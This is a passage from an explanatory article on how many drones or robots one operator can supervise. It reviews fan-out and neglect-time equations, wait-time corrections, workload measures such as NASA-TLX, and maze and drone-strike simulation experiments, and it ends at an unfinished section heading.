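# How many drones can one operator command as a swarm grows from dozens to hundreds?

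## What does it mean for one person to control many drones?

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. People on the ground either fly it directly or set it tasks that its autopilot carries out. One drone has usually kept at least one person busy. *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes a typical crew of two or more, with a pilot who handles navigation and someone else who runs the cameras and other payload. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical operations, US civil rules for small drones prohibit one person from flying more than one aircraft at a time, or acting as pilot in command or visual observer for more than one, without a waiver.

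For more than twenty years, researchers in robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied how many aircraft one person can control. The operator is the person who commands and supervises the vehicles, and operator capacity is the largest number of vehicles one operator can handle at a stated level of performance. Swarms have made the question more pressing. A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate among themselves, so that an operator can command them as a group. Others use the word more loosely. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found no agreed definition and adopted a working one much like this.

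### One search, run three ways

Suppose a hiker is missing in a wooded valley.

With a single drone, a pilot steers and watches the video, perhaps while a colleague operates the camera. Engineers call this direct control. It takes nearly all of the pilot's attention, so a second drone would need a second pilot.

With ten drones that work independently, the operator divides the valley into ten strips, gives each drone a route over its own strip and leaves the flying to the autopilots, an arrangement called supervisory control. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, write that the operator steps in when the automation is doing badly and the operator thinks a person could do better, or when something needs human judgement, such as a warm shape under the trees. Each added drone brings more of these interventions. Kolling, Walker and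 colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, use a search divided into regions as an example of work that grows in proportion to the number of robots. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) likewise describes how extra drones shorten the mission, but each one needs waypoints and someone to watch its video.

With a swarm, the operator draws a line around the valley on a map. The drones divide the area, keep out of each other's way and cover the gap if one of them turns back. An instruction addressed to the whole group is called a collective command. Kolling and colleagues point out that the number of actions the operator takes does not depend on the number of robots, provided the robots can manage their own interactions. They add that if the operator has to split the swarm and command the parts separately, the effort again rises with the number of robots, possibly steeply.

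The boundary between a supervised team and a swarm is less clear than the example suggests. In the *UAV-SwarmAgent* system, the operator types one sentence asking for some houses to be checked because one might be on fire, and software turns it into a mission for up to five drones. Giving that command looks just like commanding a swarm. But *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) defines a swarm by communication and coordination among its drones, and calls several drones sent out together without it a "proto-swarm" at most. If a drone later fails over the fourth strip, the other drones in a swarm (or a central planner) notice and reassign the strip, whereas in a supervised team the operator has to.

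### What "control" can mean

Suppose a search uses forty drones. Two technicians unpack and launch them, and one operator draws the search boundary for all forty. The operator then watches video from six drones and takes over one that has drifted too near a cliff. If any of the forty hits a power line, the operator will have to explain it. The number of drones this person controlled depends on whether control means launching them (none), tasking them (forty), watching them closely (six), intervening (one) or answering for them (forty). A headline could accurately report one, six or forty.

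The number of drones one person can control is highest if control means tasking, because a single collective command can go to any number of drones. Monitoring is more demanding. It requires what researchers call situational awareness, which *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, defines at three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what they will do next. A dot on a map gives the operator some of the first level and perhaps little of the other two. As the fleet grows, the operator has to keep switching between individual drones and the whole mission, which can both increase workload and reduce awareness.

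An operator can intervene with only about one drone at a time, however large the fleet. Verbruggen notes that supervisory control lets one person handle several systems because it requires less intensive attention, but that this is a disadvantage in an emergency, because the operator must first work out what state the system is in and what has gone wrong. An operator who lacks the time to do this makes rushed decisions and errors.

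Responsibility for a drone is separate from operating it, and can fall to someone who never touched the controls. Draft text of STANAG 4586, the NATO standard for drone control systems, provides for levels of shared use in which someone outside the unit responsible for a drone operates it or its payload. According to Verbruggen, "meaningful human control" has had several meanings in the arms-control debate, including whether a human takes part in the decision, at what stage a human can interfere, and who keeps legal responsibility. Verbruggen also doubts whether it is just to hold operators accountable for a swarm they are struggling to control. Good coordination between the drones does not reduce the work this responsibility involves. In an example from Kolling and colleagues, an operator must authenticate each weapon release in turn, so the work grows with the number of releases.

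### Three tests of capacity

Defining "control" still leaves the "stated level of performance" open. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) frame the usual question as how many vehicles an operator can supervise before workload rises, situational awareness slips and the mission suffers. Studies differ in which step of this chain they test.

One way to measure an operator's capacity is to add vehicles until the mission stops improving, and take that number as the limit. Nehme and Cummings describe a version, also from 2007, based on costs. Too few drones miss targets, while too many add operating costs without improving the mission, so the best team size is the one with the lowest total cost.

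Another test sets a threshold for workload, the demand the task places on the operator, and stops when the operator's workload crosses it, regardless of the mission score.

The remaining test is based on errors. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014), for example, measured operator overload by the damage drones took while crossing hazardous areas, and used the operator's eye movements to predict it.

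These tests can give conflicting results even within one experiment. For *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings had twelve people control teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. In each eight-minute session, the robots searched a maze for objects and carried them out. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for judging a sensor image. Any robot still in the maze when time ran out counted as lost.

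The number of objects collected rose up to six robots and then levelled off, while losses jumped between four and six robots. The plateau test therefore gives a capacity of six, and a strict limit on losses gives four. According to the paper, the best team size lies between the two and depends on what an object is worth relative to a robot. That seems right, but it makes capacity figures harder to compare, because an organisation that regards its drones as disposable will report a higher capacity than one that wants them back, even with the same operators and equipment.

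The plateau is also partly a result of how the teams were scored. Larger teams fetched objects from deeper in the maze, but the score was a simple count of objects, with no extra credit for depth. Crandall and Cummings did not intend their numbers to carry over to real teams, because the study had only twelve participants and its robots always knew exactly where they were.

Much of this research uses the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one operator can keep usefully active at once. There are equations for calculating it, but Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies so widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal figure is impractical.

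### How researchers measure workload

A workload threshold is only as reliable as the measure it uses, and measures of mental workload are questionable. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review that collected 68 different definitions of mental workload.

The standard tool for measuring subjective workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA calls the gold standard. Operators rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also pick which scale matters more in each of the fifteen possible pairs, and these choices weight the average. Many researchers now skip the weighting and average the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

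The questionnaire is cheap and easy to give, but operators usually fill it in afterwards and give a single score for the whole mission. If an operator's load is 20 for fifty minutes and 80 for the ten minutes in which three drones fail together, the average is 30, the same as for an hour of steady light work. Babaei and colleagues therefore distinguish peak, average and accumulated load, and report that nobody knows how much each affects the rating a person gives at the end. The scale is also uneven, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Scores can also be above zero when there is no demand, as two groups that had nothing to do but wait averaged 12.0 and 14.8.

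The biggest problem with using the NASA-TLX in a capacity test is that it has no established threshold for overload. Hart, who helped create the index, reviewed 550 studies that had used or discussed it in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), and concluded that the field was still a long way from a "redline", a score that would mark excessive workload across different tasks. The 2025 review by Babaei and colleagues does not provide one either. A researcher who declares an operator overloaded at a certain score is therefore using a threshold of their own choosing.

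Asking for ratings during the task avoids the problem of memory. Some studies have operators give a quick rating every few minutes, and Hunt and colleagues asked for one on a seven-point scale after every seven-second clip of a simulated swarm. Repeated ratings show how perceived demand changes over time, but they interrupt the operator and can be hard to interpret. In the Hunt experiments, people rated the same number of drones as more demanding if the swarm had just shrunk slightly than if its size had stayed the same, while their accuracy hardly changed. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a lingering effect of real effort. But Hart warned in 2006 that what people experience just before a task can affect how they rate it, and ratings alone cannot separate the two explanations.

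Researchers can measure workload without asking the operator questions by recording heart rate variability, electrical activity in the brain or pupil size. They can follow these signals second by second, which makes them attractive for systems that would adapt to a tired operator. But the heart also responds to heat, exertion and fear. Different measures of workload also often disagree, which Babaei and colleagues take as a sign that they may not be measuring the same thing.

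Performance is the most direct evidence, but it can look fine for some time while the operator is struggling, because people respond to a heavier load by trying harder or quietly lowering their goals. A light load matters for swarms too, because watching a system that rarely needs intervention can be exhausting. Hart cites boredom as a source of very high workload in monitoring tasks that seem undemanding.

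The tests also disagree in field trials. In a trial with more than a hundred vehicles funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, but the missions still succeeded, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024). The commander was repeatedly over capacity by the workload test, but apparently not by the missions' results.

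### Why armed forces want more vehicles per operator

Much of the pressure to raise the number of drones per operator is military, and much of it concerns staffing. In 2007 *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* described an effort to move from several operators per vehicle to several vehicles per operator, at a time when armed forces were trying to cut staff. Nehme and Cummings reported in the same year that the US Predator drone force already had too few operators for its missions. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, wrote that having one person control several vehicles brings more combat power to a fight with the same number of personnel.

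According to Verbruggen, European militaries had spent decades buying better but fewer weapons, until the price of each one left most of them with small numbers. Swarms of cheap drones could restore those numbers, but not if every drone needs its own crew. *GURU* reports that DARPA's starting point for military drones was at least one operator per aircraft. Its swarm programme planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, and at that ratio a team of 250 would need at least 250 operators.

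CNAS argued in 2015 that as swarms grow, human control must shift towards the swarm as a whole. Researchers disagree about how much this relieves the operator. Kolling and colleagues expect that, much of the time, robots can join or leave a swarm without changing the operator's workload. Verbruggen, writing four years later and drawing partly on their survey, says that each added vehicle makes a swarm harder to operate, because there is more to keep track of and there are more ways for the vehicles to affect each other.

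Both could be right if Kolling and colleagues are mainly describing the work of giving commands and Verbruggen the work of understanding what the swarm is doing. A larger swarm will presumably also produce more faults and blocked routes that are passed back to a person, unless the automation can handle them. If collective command removes the limit on vehicles per operator, workload and errors should stay roughly level as a swarm grows from dozens of drones to hundreds. If the limit remains, they should rise in work other than giving commands.

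## How do the fan-out and neglect-tolerance models calculate a limit?

The basic model of operator capacity treats attention as a limited amount of time. Each vehicle needs some of the operator's time at intervals, and the operator reaches the limit when the vehicles together need more time than the operator has. Researchers at Brigham Young University worked out the mathematics in the early 2000s, mostly with simulated ground robots rather than aircraft. Drone researchers still use the model, and *FleetScape* cites it in 2026 as the way to estimate the largest number of drones one person can control.

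### Attention demand and free time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a single robot that the operator has stopped watching. Just after an instruction, the robot does useful work. Later it reaches the end of its route, meets an obstacle or drifts off course, so on average its effectiveness falls the longer the operator ignores it. Neglect tolerance is how well the robot's effectiveness holds up during this time. Neglect time is how long the robot takes to fall to the lowest effectiveness the mission can accept, a threshold that someone has to choose.

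This threshold represents the "stated level of performance" in the definition of operator capacity. A lower threshold gives a longer neglect time, and so a higher capacity.

When the neglect time runs out, the operator has to spend some time getting the robot back to work, which is the interaction time. The fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up is its attention demand:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

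Whatever remains is free time, and the operator can spend it on other robots. If one robot takes a fifth of the operator's time, five of them take all of it. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand, which works out as:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can search on its own for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. Its attention demand is 30 ÷ 150, or 20%, and the fan-out is five. The operator starts the first drone, which is the "plus one" in the equation, then spends 30 seconds on each of four others and returns to the first just as its 120 seconds run out.

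With a sixth drone, a full round takes 180 seconds, but each drone still does only 150 seconds of useful work per round. Six drones working five-sixths of the time do as much work as five working all the time. So in the basic model, the mission stops improving at five drones. Extra drones only add waiting time, which later versions of the equation count separately.

The operator's capacity in this example would rise to nine if the neglect time doubled to 240 seconds, or if the interaction time halved to 15. In practice, changing one can affect the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might run unaided for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that its attention demand would rise.

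They also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into a problem. A slower robot is no help if it has to reach a target quickly, but it may be fine if it has to inspect every tree on the way. A high fan-out can therefore result from slow vehicles as well as from more autonomous ones.

### Activity time and overlap

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) first tried placing a simulated robot at random in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than those measured when people were in charge. Videotapes showed that operators redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) revised the model to include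 this gap between what a robot can do and what its operator expects of it.

Olsen and Wood switched to a quantity they could observe. Activity time runs from the moment the operator commands a robot until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their equation is:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time and neglect time differ because a robot may be working while the operator is still dealing with it. The share of the interaction time during which this happens is the overlap, so:

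activity time = (overlap × interaction time) + neglect time

A car has an overlap of nearly 1 because it is almost always moving while the driver steers, and its neglect time is close to zero. Its activity time and interaction time are therefore about equal, so its fan-out is one, meaning a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot has an overlap of zero because it stands idle during setup, but it may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out is very high.

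Dividing the second equation by the interaction time gives a fan-out equal to the overlap plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. This matches the 2003 equation when overlap is full and is one lower when there is no overlap. In the example above, the fan-out would be four if the drones hovered without doing useful work while the operator dealt with them. The operator would still have five drones in rotation, but one of them would always be idle. A difference of one hardly matters for a fleet of fifty, but many of the fan-outs that researchers measured in this period were below five.

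### Racing robots through a maze

Finding the plateau directly requires many trials at every team size. To avoid this, Olsen and Wood gave each operator far more robots than anyone could use, and took the average number that were moving as the fan-out. They accept that this is an estimate, because the surplus robots also burden the operator.

The operators had to find targets in a randomly generated maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it. They steered each robot by dragging a marker to the place where it should go. The interface was the same for three kinds of robot:

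- The simple robot headed straight for its marker and stopped at the first obstacle.
- The bouncing robot deflected off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends.
- The planning robot could sense obstacles within a fixed radius and work out the shortest way past them.

The researchers first paid students to work alone, and some took the money without trying very hard. So the researchers switched to races, with eight people in a room, identical mazes and cash prizes for the top three in each race. Measured fan-out went up a lot and became more consistent. The published figures therefore describe people competing for money, and an operator in the middle of a long shift might not match them.

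In each of the two main competitions, the eight people ran eight races with 18 robots available and 10 targets to find. Obstacles filled 35% of the maze in the first competition and 22% in the second. The paper gives no unit for activity time and treats interaction effort (activity time divided by fan-out) as a relative measure.

| Robot | Obstacles | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
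|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

With the same controls, an operator could keep as few as one or two robots busy or as many as nine, depending on the robots and the maze. Clearing away obstacles helped the planning robots most, raising their fan-out by 78%, compared with 26% for the simple ones.

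Olsen and Wood used the values in the last column to test the equation. They could not time what went on in an operator's head, so they reasoned that if the equation was right, the effort calculated from it should be the same for all three robots, because the interface was the same. They found no statistically significant difference in calculated effort between the robots in either competition.

That is fairly weak support, because a study with eight people can easily miss a real difference. In the 22% maze, bouncing robots required 26% more effort than planning robots. A third competition, with a smaller display, produced increases of about that size, which the paper treats as a real effect of the worse interface.

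In that competition, the researchers cut the display from 1600 by 1200 pixels to 800 by 600, so the maze no longer fitted on the screen and operators had to scroll. Effort rose by 46% for the simple robots, 25% for the bouncing ones and 26% for the planning ones. The smaller display reduced fan-out for the planning robots by more than a fifth, from 5.11 to 3.97.

A fourth competition varied the robots' speed. A faster robot hits its next obstacle sooner, so it needs attention sooner. When the bouncing robots went five times as fast, their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, meaning the operator could not keep even one moving all the time.

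### When the task runs out first

Performance can plateau while the operator still has attention to spare, because the mission has no useful work for more vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. If a maze contains two targets, a third robot adds nothing, however good the operator is. Crowding can also cause a plateau, because robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way.

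Olsen and Wood ran into both problems. In their early trials all the robots started in the upper left corner, which gave them only a short edge of unexplored territory to work on. As the explored area grew, more robots could have worked along its edge, but by then the operators were concentrating on the ones in front and had left the others behind. Spreading the robots around the outside of the maze solved this, although it made the search less realistic.

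The original plan also included mazes that the operator could see in full from the start. Those saturated much earlier, because reaching a known target takes less work than exploring, so every race used hidden mazes. Even in hidden mazes, the number of active robots rose early in a run and then fell as the operators found the targets. An average over the whole run is therefore lower than the number an operator handled at the busiest point.

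Task saturation may also have contributed to the plateau at six robots in the 2007 experiment by Crandall and Cummings. Participants could see only six objects at the start, and two more appeared each minute, so a team of eight may at times have had too little to fetch. But the larger teams also lost more robots, which suggests that participants also struggled to attend to them all.

### Measuring neglect with a second task

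Counting active robots requires a real or simulated fleet. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) aimed to predict capacity from measurements of individual robots instead. They gave the operator another task to draw attention away from the robot for a known length of time.

*Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (2003) describes an early version that Crandall had tried with four people. The participants steered a real robot around a university building by joystick while doing two-digit sums. According to Olsen and Goodrich, people did many more sums and drove slightly better when the robot helped with the steering. The extra sums are a rough measure of free time.

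The 2005 paper describes a larger study in which 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. Participants could work on a robot for as long as they liked. When they left it, the software locked them out of it for a random period (10 to 60 seconds for the most independent robots) and gave them a second robot or some arithmetic to work on. The software scored each robot throughout by how fast it was approaching its goal, as a share of its fastest possible progress.

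Crandall and colleagues used these scores to draw two curves, one for how performance decays during neglect and one for how it recovers when the operator returns. Recovery is delayed while the operator works out what has happened to the robot, and performance may keep falling in the meantime, so the operator has to return before it reaches the threshold. Once a researcher has chosen a threshold, the two curves give the neglect time and the interaction time, which are used in the fan-out equation to calculate how many robots one operator can manage.

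The researchers had some participants steer a robot with a joystick, some tell it what to do at the next junction, and others lay out a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while the others had dropped to zero or close to it. An operator with a joystick had to give a robot almost constant attention just to keep it at an average of about 30% of capacity.

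The waypoint robots looked better in every respect in the simulation. The advantage shrank when eight students drove a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as the second task. Waypoint control still tolerated neglect better, but the junction-by-junction method reached higher performance. Most of the difference came from navigation errors. The real robot could not determine its exact position, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints operators had put on the map. Neglect times from a simulator are likely to be too long if the simulated vehicles make no navigation errors.

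Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) found in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* that each control method had a best level of operator attention, and that attention beyond that level made the robot perform worse.

### Mixed teams

The fan-out equation applies to identical vehicles, but real teams may combine drones that search wide areas with others that inspect buildings up close. The 2003 and 2005 papers each offer a test of whether one operator can handle a given mixture.

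The 2003 test adds up the drones' attention demands, and a team is not feasible if the total is more than 100%. For example, a team might have two search drones, each with a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, and one inspection drone, for which both times are 20 seconds. The search drones demand 20% each and the inspection drone 50%. The total is 90%, so the team passes the test.

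The 2005 test requires every vehicle's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others, and the same team fails it. The inspection drone needs attention again after 20 seconds, but the two search drones together take 60 seconds of the operator's time. Even one search drone takes 30 seconds, so the inspection drone will fall below the threshold unless the operator can break off partway through. The first test requires only enough time in total, while the 2005 test also requires that the operator can be free when a vehicle needs help. For identical vehicles, both tests reduce to the fan-out equation.

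Crandall and colleagues tested how well measurements of individual robots predicted a team's performance. They measured two control methods with 13 people and used the results to predict how quickly operators with three robots would collect nine goals under every mixture of the two methods. Another 24 people then did the task. The predictions ranked the mixtures almost correctly, and the predicted times were close to the real ones in the easier mazes.

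In the most complex mazes, teams with the less independent robots did much better than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so the overloaded operators placed the robots in different parts of the maze and left each one idle until a goal appeared nearby. The model's prediction was based on every robot having its own job and needing regular attention.

### What the equation takes for granted

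That result depended on breaking the assumption that the vehicles are independent. Crandall and colleagues define robots as independent only if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Ten drones searching ten separate strips come close to meeting this definition, but a swarm does not. Interdependence could raise or lower the number of drones one operator can command. Drones that cover for one another reduce the need for intervention, but a fault in one may also disturb its neighbours.

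The model also assumes that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time. A collective command breaks this assumption because it spreads one interaction over many vehicles, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes. Perkins argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) that the older models cannot handle such commands because they allow only one-to-one interaction.

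Olsen and Goodrich doubted from the start that interaction time stays constant as the team grows. They divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the command. They expected planning to depend very little on team size, but choosing and understanding get harder with a larger team because the operator has more robots to look over and more situations to keep in mind. Software can choose the next robot automatically, but the operator still has to find out what is wrong with it, and may find this harder without knowing why the software picked it. They thought the effort of understanding each new situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

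The 2004 speed experiment supports them. As the bouncing robots slowed down and operators kept more of them active, the calculated effort rose from 2.53 to 3.51, although the interface and the robots' intelligence stayed the same. Olsen and Wood attribute the rise to monitoring and switching between robots. Dividing the average activity time by the average fan-out at each speed gives a smaller rise, from about 2.5 to 3.05. With the simple robots, by contrast, effort was highest at the fastest speed, when the operator struggled to keep even one going. Olsen and Wood conclude that the work itself changes when fan-out is very low.

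Crandall and Cummings found no such rise in 2007. Interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but they measured the time an operator spent deciding which robot to help separately, so that figure would leave out some of the extra time a larger team takes. Neglect time changed most, because it depends partly on how busy the operator is. With two robots, people fussed over routes and cut the neglect periods short, while with eight they let the robots continue to more distant goals. As a result, the equation's predicted fan-out depended on the size of the team measured. Only the data from six and eight robots led to a prediction between four and six, the range where performance was actually best.

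If each added drone makes every interaction slightly longer, the limit falls much more for a large team than for a small one. Suppose that the drones in the earlier example need 30 seconds of attention per interaction in a team of one, and 3 seconds more for each drone added. The limit falls from five drones to four. If better autopilots extended the neglect time tenfold, to 1,200 seconds, the limit would be 16 drones, compared with 41 if the interaction time stayed constant.

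## Why do operators manage fewer vehicles than the basic equation predicts?

The basic equation assumes that the operator gets to each drone the moment it needs attention. In practice, two drones may need help at once, or one may circle for a minute before the operator notices that it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) call this lost time "wait time" and argue that a capacity estimate that ignores it will be too high.

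### Three kinds of waiting

Some waiting happens during the interaction, after the operator has selected the drone. The operator still has to work out what is wrong and decide what to do, and the drone may do nothing useful until the new command arrives. These waits are short and frequent with a joystick but can be long if a drone needs a whole new mission.

A drone waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another one. Cummings and Mitchell argue that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when several drones have problems at once, all but one have to wait.

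A drone also waits when the operator has not noticed that it needs help, and this delay can last from seconds to minutes. Operators may miss the problem because they are overloaded, or because they are bored and have grown complacent about the automation.

The interaction time already includes the waiting that happens during an interaction. The revised equation therefore adds only the other two kinds:

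wait time = time in queues + time before the operator notices

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

In the paper's notation, the second line is FO = NT ÷ (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1. The brackets around WTI show that the wait during the interaction (WTI) is part of the interaction time (IT), not multiplied by it.

In the earlier example, a drone could search alone for 120 seconds and then needed 30 seconds of attention, which gave a fan-out of five. If each drone also waits 30 seconds for the operator, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 60 + 1, or three.

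The equation counts each second of waiting as a second of interaction. That is reasonable if the operator was idle while a drone's problem went unnoticed, but harder to defend when drones queue for attention. If one drone waits 30 seconds while the operator helps another, the same 30 seconds count as wait time for the first and interaction time for the second, although the operator spent them only once. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not an exact forecast, but this double counting could make it too low even for an upper limit.

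Some queueing is unavoidable, even if the operator notices every problem immediately. The basic equation's answer of five drones holds only if they need help at evenly spaced times. If requests for help arise at random and the time needed to handle each one is just as random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 37 seconds per round for a team of five, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. With three drones, the average wait is about 14 seconds. Wait time therefore depends on team size, so a value measured with a team of one size will be wrong for a team of another.

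Recent estimates of how many robots one person can look after have the same problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help, estimates from single-robot measurements that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

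### An experiment with four aircraft

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew their planned routes on their own. The operator rerouted them when threats or targets changed, made sure they armed and fired within set time windows, and answered questions from a simulated superior officer.

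Twelve people took part, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Each used one of four versions of the mission schedule, so only three people tried each version:

- The manual version was a table of targets and times.
- The passive version showed the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone.
- The active version also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them.
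- The "superactive" version made no suggestions, but armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator used a 30-second chance to veto.

The superactive version uses management by exception, in which the automation proceeds unless a person objects. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen.

The average wait was 81.5 seconds during interactions, 35.0 seconds in queues and 263.7 seconds before the operator noticed a problem. Typically, an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

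The active version's suggestions made matters worse in the harder session. Operators fixated on clearing the busy periods the software predicted and repeatedly asked to move target times. Each suggestion solved one conflict but could create another. While they worked on the schedule, they lost track of the drones, and several large queues built up late in the session. Operators using this version had longer queues than those using the plain timelines or the superactive version, though the difference from the plain timelines was not statistically significant.

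Cummings and Mitchell then put the times from the harder session into both equations. Including wait time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the schedule, so a prediction of ten drones would fall to between about three and six. The 36% drop was for the superactive version, where the software armed and fired and the operator still failed to notice other problems.

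These percentages are differences between two calculations. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people would fail with the larger number the basic equation allowed. The software also inferred attention from mouse clicks, so it may have treated operators who studied the screen without clicking as not having noticed. That would inflate the largest of the three waits. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the lengths of the waits do not apply to a real mission.

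Cummings and Mitchell also wanted to measure separately the time an operator needs to understand a drone's situation again after dealing with another. They could not, because clicks show when an operator selects a drone but not when the operator has understood what it is doing.

### Teams of two, four, six and eight

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) varied the size of the team in a maze experiment and found the best results with four to six robots. They also report how long the robots waited, measured from the moment a robot reached its goal until the participant gave it something else to do.

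The times in the table below are averages in seconds. The fifth column is the team size multiplied by the share of time that a robot was not waiting. The last column is the result of the wait-time equation.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Robots not waiting, on average | Fan-out with wait time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.19 | 22.26 | 8.71 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.86 | 36.63 | 26.88 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
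| 6 | 15.82 | 44.67 | 45.03 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.74 | 52.22 | 67.58 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The share of time each robot spent waiting rose quickly, from less than a fifth with two robots to about half with eight.

The wait-time equation predicted a capacity of less than two robots, whichever robot team supplied the data. Crandall and Cummings call these predictions pessimistic but consistent, because neglect time and wait time rose together and roughly cancelled out. But the equation is supposed to set an upper limit, and people did best with two or three times as many robots as it allowed. Each added robot spent more time idle but still did some work. A team of eight with half its robots waiting had more busy robots than a team of four.

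The basic equation's highest estimate in this experiment was 4.32 robots, which did not exceed the best team size. That estimate came from the team of eight, which had about four robots working or receiving attention at any time, so it looks slightly too high compared with the number of robots kept busy. Whether the equation overestimates capacity therefore depends partly on whether a researcher measures capacity by the best team size or by the number of robots kept busy.

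The share of time an operator is busy may also limit how many vehicles they can manage. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The times in the table imply that participants spent about 74% of their time interacting with robots in the team of two, and 93% in the team of eight. By the 70% rule they were overloaded with two robots, yet they collected more objects with four and more again with six. People with only two robots had time to give their routes extra attention, so a high percentage may reflect optional work rather than overload.

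Much of the participants' work had little to do with steering. Those who were quicker at the map task, which stood in for judging sensor images, tended to score higher (the correlation between task time and score was about −0.72), and several thought this task had determined how well they did. Even if a drone navigated perfectly, its operator would still have to judge the images.

### The ranges of 8 to 12 and 12 to 16

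Papers on swarms often quote a range for how many robots one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work for a range of 8 to 12, and concludes that large swarms need more abstract control than directing each robot. The range therefore applies to robots that the operator commands individually.

Eight and twelve are also the highest figures in a 2008 summary by Cummings and Mitchell. They wrote that operators in simulations had controlled one to twelve aircraft and one to eight ground vehicles, at various levels of autonomy. Quoting only the top figures makes the limit look higher and much more settled than the experiments showed.

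*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about eight robots per operator, and that they said it depends heavily on the task. In Olsen and Wood's two main maze competitions, only the planning robots in the less cluttered maze came near that number.

The higher range, 12 to 16 vehicles, comes from work by Cummings and colleagues, who linked capacity to the vehicles' level of autonomy. Researchers have cited it as the top of a scale that begins with two or three people controlling a single robot. This range assumes favourable conditions, and an operator who has to steer or inspect every image is unlikely to reach it.

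The experiments behind such numbers are hard to compare. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, list 17 earlier experiments with simulated teams. In some, participants worked out the strategy, in others they only handed out tasks, and in a few they rescued robots that got stuck. By their assessment, only five experiments discussed or measured how the team scaled, and only one tried to isolate the time the operator spent on individual robots. They describe the state of practice outside simulations as one robot per person or fewer, but their source dates from 2005.

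### Telling the operator where to look

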